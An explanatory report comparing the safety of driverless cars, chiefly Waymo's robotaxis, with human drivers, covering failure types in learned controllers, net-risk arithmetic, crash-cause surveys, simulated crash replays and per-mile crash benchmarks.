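# Robot safety against human error: accident rates, flawed algorithms and unfamiliar situations

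## The comparison and its terms

Robots now do many jobs in which human mistakes injure and kill people, such as driving passengers through city traffic, welding and lifting in factories, moving instruments inside patients and keeping aircraft on course. The question is whether giving such a job to a robot reduces total harm, counting both the accidents it causes and the ones it prevents. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, because people drive enormous distances, police and regulators record crashes, and a few companies now run cars without a human driver.

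The case for robots starts with the fact that software does not drink, fall asleep or glance at a phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found that the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a Google project, have fewer crashes per mile than people do in the same cities. In the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey contrasted driverless cars with human drivers, "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Robots also have an advantage that builds up over time, because a correction to a robotaxi's software can reach every car in the fleet, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

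The case for caution starts from that same shared software, because if every car runs one computer driver, every car also has its faults. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point to a power cut that darkens the traffic signals, an overloaded phone network or a botched update as events that could make hundreds of cars fail together, which human drivers are unlikely to do. They think part of the problem is that machine learning is brittle in novel situations. A person will usually steer round a sofa on a motorway even if they have never seen one there. An earlier review of government policy, *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), noted both that human error is involved in at least 90% of accidents by common estimates and that automated vehicles bring safety problems of their own.

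Both claims can be true of the same machine. They concern different quantities, and the real dispute is over how large each one is.

### Human error and robot failure

Crash researchers use "human error" to cover more than carelessness. Between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, sent investigators to thousands of crash scenes. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) divides the drivers' failures they found into recognition errors (such as distraction), decision errors (such as misjudging a gap or driving too fast for the conditions), performance errors (such as overcorrecting the steering) and non-performance (mostly sleep). The survey is also the origin of the claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes, an interpretation NHTSA itself rejects. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports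 a reanalysis of the case files that added a category for wrong predictions about other road users and grouped drink, drugs, illness and sleep as incapacitation.

Both schemes reduce to failures of perception, decision and execution, plus impairment, which worsens the other three. Speeding and tailgating count as decision errors even though the driver chose them. This matters for the comparison because a robot can't get drowsy, but it will avoid speeding only if its engineers set it to drive more slowly than some passengers would like.

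A robot can also fail in perception, decision-making or control. Engineers tend to classify its failures by the stage of development at which they arose, so they know what to repair.

A wrong specification means the engineers asked for the wrong behaviour or left a case out. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a driving system that broke the law while working as designed, because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

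A program has a software defect when it departs from its design. Waymo's school-bus recall may be an example. A recall is the formal correction of a safety defect, and for a driverless car it is often a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that one release introduced the fault and another removed it.

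Misperception is a false picture of the surroundings, and it can occur even when the sensors work. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi behind a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's sensors detected both halves, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the back half, so the car hit the back of the bus.

An unfamiliar situation, which engineers call out-of-distribution, differs from the training data in a way that affects how the controller performs. Such situations often turn a hidden weakness into dangerous behaviour. The automotive standard ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that does this a triggering condition.

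Real failures do not always fit one category. Waymo told NHTSA, the regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane, slow down, and still not stop. Failing to stop after correctly detecting the flood could come from a poor specification, a lack of floods in the training data, or both.

### How a learned controller differs from a hand-written one

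To handle a lane that a road crew has closed with a row of cones, a programmer might write this rule: if the sensors report three or more cones in a line across the lane, treat the lane as closed and merge. Anyone who reads the rule can see that two cones will not trigger it.

A learned controller is software that chooses a robot's actions using a model fitted to data instead of hand-written rules. Its engineers collect many recordings of lane closures, pair each with the right response, and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those responses. None of these numbers is a rule about cones, and engineers cannot easily tell from them whether the model relies on the cones' colour, the slant of the row, or the lit arrow board that usually stands beside it.

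Engineers accept this because they often have no alternative. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), they mostly turn to learned models where they cannot write a full specification. They then have no full specification to test the result against. Most robots mix the two methods. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) divide a robot's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and place the learned parts in understanding and deciding.

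The training distribution is the range of situations the training data come from and how often each one occurs. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "lane closed". The distribution has two parts: p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), which answer is correct for a given input. Developers often assume that training, test and service data all come from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. When this assumption holds, a good test score predicts good performance in service. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) states that accuracy usually drops significantly outside the training distribution.

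The assumption can fail because the world changes. When a model trained on daytime images is used at night, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Cones look different in the dark but still mean a closed lane. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift, and a blurred camera or heavier rain than the designers expected can also cause one.

A model can also fail because its data lacked rare cases from the start. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the true distribution in the world from the sample developers collect. A rare kind of road closure may exist in the world but be missing from the sample. Testing on more data of the same sort will hardly expose the gap. If an odd closure makes up one in 100,000 test images, a model that gets it wrong every time loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

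This problem may be worse for robots in homes and workshops. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that developers mainly gather recordings of experts succeeding at a task. Recording dangerous situations could endanger people, so a kitchen robot may have been trained on recordings of a thousand successful meals but none of a pan catching fire.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as out of bounds

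The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds or workplaces that engineers designed a robot for. They describe it in words, for example as certain freeways, without snow, up to a given speed. The training distribution exists only in the data, so the two boundaries need not match. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it. If the rare sign appears in only a few training images, the model may still never have learned it.

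The coned-off lane gives four cases. Suppose that the operational design domain covers one city's freeways, by day and night, without snow.

| | Familiar to the controller | Unfamiliar to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operational design domain | Upright orange cones with an arrow board, in daylight | A night closure with half the cones flat and no arrow board |
| Outside it | The same standard closure, in a city the company has not approved | Cones half buried in snow |

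The car would probably cope with the standard closure in the wrong city, though its makers have given no grounds for relying on that. The night closure is more worrying because the car is allowed to operate there, so a check of location, weather and speed finds no problem, and the model has little information to work from.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times across 11 and 19 April. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, adds that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The failure to recognise a zone suggests an unfamiliar situation,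 while the wrong priority looks more like a fault in specification. Waymo first responded by restricting freeway driving, which in effect shrank the cars' operational design domain until it could update the software.

Someone also has to keep the robot inside its domain. Koopman and Widen observe that older safety practice left this to human judgement, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. A robot without a supervisor must do this itself, and must also respond safely when a sudden storm puts it outside the domain mid-trip.

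How much of this the machine does depends on its level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car assists with the driving while a human driver stays alert and ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself in specified conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats only Levels 3 and above as performing the complete driving task. A Level 2 crash involves a person and a machine driving together, so it is weak evidence about driverless operation, in which no human in the vehicle could take over. IIHS also warns that the monotony of supervising the car can wear down the driver's attention.

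### The net-risk formula

The two claims fit into one line of arithmetic:

robot risk = human risk × (1 − share avoided) + new risk

Human risk is the harm that occurs when people do a task. The share avoided is the fraction of that harm that disappears when a robot does the task, and new risk is the harm from accidents that a person would not have had. Suppose people have 100 accidents over some distance. A robot covering the same distance avoids 80 of them, which leaves 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20. It also has 15 new ones, for a total of 35. The robot has fewer accidents than people as long as it adds fewer than it avoids. Engineers call such a result a positive risk balance, and in 2017 a German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated cars.

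Human risk depends heavily on where people drive. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile varies about fivefold with the type of road alone. The share of that risk a robot car avoids may be credited to the wrong technology. They imagine a robot car whose whole advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which a human driver could also have had, while its computer driver makes it slightly less safe. The new risk that robot cars introduce includes harm that crash counts don't record. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 occasions on which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Delaying a fire engine is dangerous, although nobody definitively showed that a person was harmed in these cases.

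A count of accidents treats them all as equal, whereas safety standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity. Suppose that one in 100 of the human accidents kills someone, including among the 20 that remain, but that one in ten of the 15 new accidents does, perhaps because the car does not brake for something it fails to recognise. Expected deaths then rise by 70%, from 1 to 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, even though accidents fall by 65%. With these accident numbers, expected deaths increase once the new accidents are a little more than five times as deadly as the old ones.

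The verdict can also depend on who gets hurt. Suppose 90 of the 100 human accidents injure people in cars and 10 injure pedestrians. If the robot avoids 80% of each, 18 and 2 remain. If all 15 new accidents involve pedestrians, their total rises from 10 to 17 even though the overall figure falls to 35. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the ethicist Lin's view that society might reject a similar trade involving cyclists instead of pedestrians, and a 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm even when the total drops. But refusing the robot means accepting 65 more accidents, which also harm real people. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, but it shows that judging a robot requires a breakdown of its accidents by severity and by victim, not just a total.

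No one kind of study measures every term. Surveys of crash causes help estimate the share avoided. Crash rates measure robot risk as a whole and compare it with a human benchmark, the accident rate of people doing the same task in comparable places. They do not separate old accidents from new ones, and the distance driven limits how well they can rule out chance. Investigations of individual failures show what new risk consists of but seldom how large it is. Experiments that put learned controllers into changed conditions measure one factor of new risk, the chance of failure in an unfamiliar situation. Studies of detection and handover measure another, the chance that nothing catches the failure in time. Records from factories, operating theatres and aircraft provide partial values of the same terms for other work. Public attitude surveys measure none of the terms, but they indicate how far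 below human risk people want robot risk to be. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to combine all this evidence.

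## What causes accidents, and which ones a robot would avoid

The share of crashes that a robot would avoid is not the same as the share caused by human error. People who argue for driverless cars often cite the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, which comes from NHTSA's crash survey of 2005 to 2007. Researchers have since tried to estimate directly what share a robot would avoid, first by sorting old crashes by the driver's mistake and later by replaying crashes in simulation with software in place of one driver.

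### The 94% figure

Congress required the survey, which was meant to record the moments before a crash. Existing databases contained little about those moments. Investigators visited crashes in which at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing. NHTSA's manual for the data describes at least 600 items of information per crash, covering the drivers, vehicles, road and surroundings. NHTSA counts 6,949 investigated crashes. The 94% figure comes from a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes, which represents about 2.2 million nationwide.

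For each crash, the investigators identified a "critical pre-crash event", the circumstance that led to the first impact. They then normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), and to the vehicle, the environment or an unknown source in about 2% each.

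Suppose a hedge hides part of a junction, and a driver with worn tyres glances left too briefly, pulls out and cannot stop in time. The hedge and the tyres both contributed, but the investigator would probably record the brief glance as the critical reason. The crash would then count towards the 94%, even though trimming the hedge might have prevented it. This is why NHTSA wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The survey recorded contributing factors separately, but it may have missed some mechanical faults because investigators only looked over the outside of the vehicles.

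*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error. This misreads the survey, which included crashes because a vehicle was towed, not because someone was seriously injured.

Robots might prevent fewer than 94% of crashes even if drivers did cause 94%, because a robot takes over the driver's whole job, including the parts it may do badly. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved a recognition error and 7% a non-performance error, mostly sleep. Another 33% involved a decision error, such as a false assumption about what somebody else would do. A robot also has to predict what other people will do. A person in a modern car might now avoid some of the same crashes too. According to NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), stability control and lane-departure warnings were only starting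 to appear in new models at the time.

### The estimate of one third

IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) reanalyzed the survey's case files and produced a narrower estimate, that self-driving vehicles would avoid about a third of crashes if every vehicle drove itself but took the same risks that people take. This assumes that the vehicles would avoid crashes in which the driver's only errors were in sensing and perceiving (23% of crashes) or the driver was incapacitated (10%). Another 61% involved poor driving decisions, such as speeding or misjudging what other drivers intended. Vehicle failures accounted for 2%, and the remaining 4% were unknown.

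NHTSA's categories would have given a higher share, since recognition and non-performance errors together make up about 990,000 of the 2,189,000 crashes, or 45%. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from the word "only" in the IIHS rule. If a driver was both distracted and speeding, IIHS did not assume that better perception would have prevented the crash.

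The estimate of a third assumes that sensors work perfectly, as IIHS did, so it is too high if they sometimes fail. It could also be too low, because robots may drive more cautiously than people.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of driverless-car companies and advocacy groups, objected on the second ground the day the study came out. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* reports that the coalition compared the IIHS assumption to "saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE (2020) argued that companies can program their cars never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour that the study blamed for 38% of crashes. Adding this to the 34% in early press reports gives 72%.

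PAVE had a point about design, since Waymo does build its software to stay within the speed limit. But each company decides whether its cars obey the law, and the maker of the car that rolled through stop signs decided against it. The 72% figure also assumes the same perfect sensors as the original third, and it further assumes that every crash involving speeding or lawbreaking would be avoided if the car obeyed the rules.

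This further assumption is easier to accept for some rules than for others. A speed limit is a number that a programmer can enforce. What speed is too fast for fog or a crowded pavement is a matter of judgement, and IIHS noted that robots would sometimes need to go more slowly than a human driver. Following distance falls in between, since the car can calculate a safe gap if it has measured the vehicle ahead correctly.

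Road data give PAVE some support on following distance. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, although the Waymo figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, but this cannot confirm the 72%, because it already includes any crashes that the robots added and describes one company's cars on city streets they share with human drivers.

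### Replaying real crashes

Sorting crashes by type of error shows which ones a robot might avoid, but not whether a particular robot would. Counterfactual replay tests this by running the robot's software in a reconstruction of a real crash. The best-known example is Waymo's *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), which covers the fatal crashes of 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis. The study had five steps.

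1. **Reconstruct the crash.** An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs, witness statements and other records to work out how everyone moved before the impact. The firm did not know that Waymo would use its work.
2. **Assign the roles.** The initiator is the road user who made the first unexpected move, such as turning across oncoming traffic. The responder had to react to it. Neither label implies fault.
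3. **Line up the robot.** Suppose the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit. Software that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They started the robot far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.
4. **Run the simulation.** Waymo's driving software received simulated sensor data with realistic range and delay. The other road user never braked or swerved, which usually makes the test harder, because real drivers often do. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.
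5. **Compare the outcomes.** They classed each crash as avoided, less severe, unchanged or worse, using the estimated risk of serious injury.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those years, and the researchers obtained usable records for 92. They excluded crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph and in places that Waymo's maps did not cover, and they did not substitute the robot for motorcycles, heavy vehicles or cars with trailers. That left 72 crashes. In some of them the software could replace each driver in turn, so the researchers ran 91 simulations.

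| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators was close to guaranteed, because the sample consisted of drivers who had already made a mistake. They had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small, and the software avoided these crashes by driving normally. Almost any sober, attentive person would have avoided them too. The result still supports PAVE's argument that following the rules prevents many crashes, as long as the car correctly detects the light and the lane.

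The responder cases are a harder test, because somebody else has already done something dangerous. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no urgent manoeuvre, which the study defines as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning equally sharply. It avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians, nine of whom were crossing without the right of way. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

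In all four crashes that the software made less severe, a vehicle turned left across the robot's path. In the best case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) accurately reports that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which the robot was not struck from behind, but this figure counts a 35 mph collision as a success.

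Other features of the study probably make the robot look safer than it is. All the crashes happened on dry roads. The researchers usually did not know where the surrounding traffic had been, so the simulations may lack vehicles that would have blocked the robot's view. They also reconstructed each crash only once, sometimes from sparse police records, and a slightly different speed or position could have changed the outcome. The researchers all worked for Waymo. The results do not transfer easily to other places, because only six of the 91 simulations involved a single vehicle leaving the road, a type of crash that makes up a larger share of fatal crashes in the rest of the country. The numbers are also historical, since they describe software from February 2021.

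### Comparison with an always-attentive driver

Driving better than someone who crashed is a low standard for a robot. The average driver is a higher standard, but Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or aggressive. They consider it equally legitimate to compare a robot with how well a person is capable of driving.

For this second comparison, Waymo built a model that its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) calls NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody brakes or swerves hard. The model represents how quickly such a driver would respond and what they would do, though no real person is this consistent.

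Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, returned to the Chandler crashes and tested Waymo's software and the human driver model as responders in 16 conflicts. The software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The model made another five less severe and had no effect on the last one. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk, against 84% for the model. Waymo had already announced in 2022 that its software outperformed the model in simulated fatal crashes, so the result is probably weak evidence about its current cars.

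The model starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates how well the modeled human reacts, but it also assumes that human approached as carefully as the robot did. A real attentive driver might have arrived faster and had less time to brake.

Most of the robot's advantage over the original drivers may have come from careful driving and constant attention. The 16 conflicts match in number the 2021 study's 12 crashes avoided by an urgent manoeuvre plus the four that became less severe. If these are the same cases, there were 36 responder crashes in which the robot was not struck from behind, and the software avoided 32 of them. An attentive driver with the same careful approach would have avoided 30, made up of the 20 that never became urgent and 10 of the other 16. The software's better evasive action would then have prevented only two more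 crashes.

A difference of two crashes in 16 is too small to show that the robot generally reacts better than an attentive person. The result also depends on how the researchers modelled that person, and Waymo developed both the model and the software being tested.

Replaying crashes can also reveal a robot's weaknesses. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) builds test situations from real crashes and sorts the results by how close the vehicles came to colliding. A minimum time to collision of zero means a crash, and anything above two seconds counts as risk-free. The study describes the crash category as one that automated cars currently struggle to handle. This kind of search can show engineers what to fix, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often cars would crash on the road, because it seeks out difficult cases.

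### Accidents missing from the crash files

All these estimates start from crashes that people had, so they measure the share a robot would avoid and almost none of the new risk it might add. If thousands of drivers steer safely round a half-flattened row of cones at night, there is no crash to replay, so a robot that would drive into the closed lane could still score perfectly in every replay. The 2021 Chandler study acknowledges that human crashes may not represent those a widely deployed robot would have.

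The omission could matter a great deal, because people handle the vast majority of ordinary driving situations safely. Suppose people meet a million awkward situations and crash in 100 of them. A replay study tests the robot on those 100, and the robot avoids every crash. But if it crashes in just one in 10,000 of the other 999,900 situations, it adds about 100 crashes, which cancels the gain.

One type of simulation does start from the robot's own driving. During supervised testing, a human driver sometimes takes over because the car seems about to do something wrong. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo then simulates what would have happened without the takeover. The company considers these simulations more realistic than invented scenarios because they use what the car and everyone around it actually did up to that moment. They can reveal a crash that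 a person would not have had. However, the outcome after the takeover depends partly on a model of how other people would have reacted, and Waymo expects that future models may change some of the results. The method also cannot examine a mistake that the test driver missed, because there is no takeover to simulate from.

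## Crash rates of driverless cars against human drivers

Crash rates on public roads include crashes that no person would have had, which replays of human crashes leave out. Waymo is the only company that has published enough driverless mileage for a detailed comparison. Its cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the same cities, according to both its own count and an independent one. Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the human crash rate, because nobody records ordinary driving as closely as robotaxis record their own.

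### Building a human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. For human drivers, Waymo takes crash counts from state databases of police reports and mileage from official traffic estimates. It includes only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates.

The comparison depends heavily on location. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints Waymo's finding that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Comparing a robotaxi with a national average would therefore overstate its safety relative to local drivers in Boston and understate it in Memphis.

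Human and robotaxi crash rates also have to use the same unit. When two cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

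NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore multiplies the police count of injury crashes by 100/68, or about 1.47, to estimate the full number. It does not adjust the counts of serious-injury and airbag crashes, which probably makes those two human benchmarks slightly too low and puts Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city.

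The last step adjusts for the streets the fleet uses. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with that mix of streets would average 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. A fleet with a rate of four would then have about a third fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving the same mix of streets, even though its rate is above the city average. Waymo does this calculation with a grid of small map areas.

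Waymo still cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, because the official traffic estimates are annual averages, even though driving late at night is more dangerous. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, thinks a meaningful benchmark has to account for time of day, region and type of road. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison does not cover driving in it.

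Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. The same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers, but it could hide some new risk. If a robotaxi stops oddly and a driver swerves around it and hits a wall, the crash does not count against the robotaxi.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these rates itself.

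| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and three serious-injury crashes where it predicts 58. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and each crash is classified by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a hurt cyclist counts as much as a hurt passenger. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%.

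The cities differ, mostly because of their human drivers.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

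Waymo's injury crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 across cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but they show a larger improvement over human drivers in San Francisco because the human rate there is so high. An error in a city's benchmark would therefore change that city's result more than any difference in how the robotaxis drove.

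Waymo's record varies more by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404. Waymo also had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and seven involving pedestrians instead of 93. Injury crashes involving cyclists were 86% below the benchmark, and those involving motorcyclists were 82% below. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury instead of 169. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them the other driver probably hit the robotaxi, as the independent data below suggest.

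All these benchmarks cover surface streets. Waymo's cars also use freeways, but the company says it has too few freeway miles to compare separately and plans to do so later. It doesn't make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway miles. If they do, Waymo's rate is slightly too low for a fair comparison, since freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile. The effect is probably small. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and had no crashes, the injury rate on surface streets would be 0.74 and the reduction 80%.

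A more basic objection is that Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can check the crashes but must rely on Waymo for the mileage. Even so, Waymo's injury rate would match the benchmark only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it reports.

The figures also average over years of different software. An example in Waymo's notes uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later total implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate seems to have halved, although changes in where the cars drive or how Waymo counts crashes may explain some of the drop. An average over so many releases could also hide one that crashed more often.

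### Insurance claims and better human drivers

These figures follow earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. The first, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and compared eleven crash types, finding the largest reduction at junctions. From the first study to the current figures, the reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

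Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to count third-party liability claims, which are demands for money from people who say the insured car harmed them or their property. The human benchmark came from claims in the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the follow-up found nine property claims and two injury claims, at rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers.

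Claims come closer to measuring responsibility than crash counts do, because a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi usually has no claim against its owner. However, two injury claims is a very small sample, and people file some claims long after the crash.

In the same study, Swiss Re also compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard far too low, and the average certainly includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. The comparison with newer cars addresses only the last of these.

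Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the human benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The Insurance Institute estimated in 2020 that incapacity or errors of perception alone accounted for roughly a third of crashes. Removing a third of the injury crashes from the human benchmark used for Waymo leaves about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 73% lower. This is a rough calculation, and the estimate comes from old crashes, so it may not fit today's drivers. The adjusted benchmark also still includes people who speed or misjudge gaps, and a person who avoided those errors as well would have a crash rate much closer to Waymo's.

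Waymo defends using the average driver as a benchmark by arguing that it shows what happens when robotaxis replace existing traffic. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the streets become safer. It is less useful for judging whether a robot makes mistakes that a careful person would not.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Raw crash counts make robotaxis look worse. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024. The company had also put more cars on the road. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, the Waymo car was standing still. Companies have also had to report contacts that most drivers would ignore. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

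NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, so totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Waymo (2025) had to publish notes on how it handled the new threshold.

Teoh and colleagues, the Insurance Institute researchers whose July 2026 study found a 68% lower crash rate, read the reports to screen out trivial ones. They merged duplicates among 1,692 records covering July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then removed 239 that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. They also excluded two with unusable descriptions, leaving 736 crashes across all companies.

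For each crash, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted "maybe" as yes. By this standard, 159 crashes, or 22%, were reportable. Waymo cars were in 89 of these, 64 of them while driverless. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

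The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. With all 372 driverless crashes included, Waymo's rate was 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of those crashes were reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

The crash reports partly check the researchers' classification, since they mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable, 42% of those they called possibly reportable and 16% of those they rejected. If 16% of the rejected Waymo crashes belonged in the count, Waymo's total would rise to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

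IIHS estimates that Waymo's crash rate is lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, too few to be informative. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles. Waymo drove mainly in the dense city during those years, whereas the human figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. The institute did not reweight for this difference, and doing so would probably have increased Waymo's advantage. The human count in Phoenix may also include more minor crashes, because drivers must report damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California.

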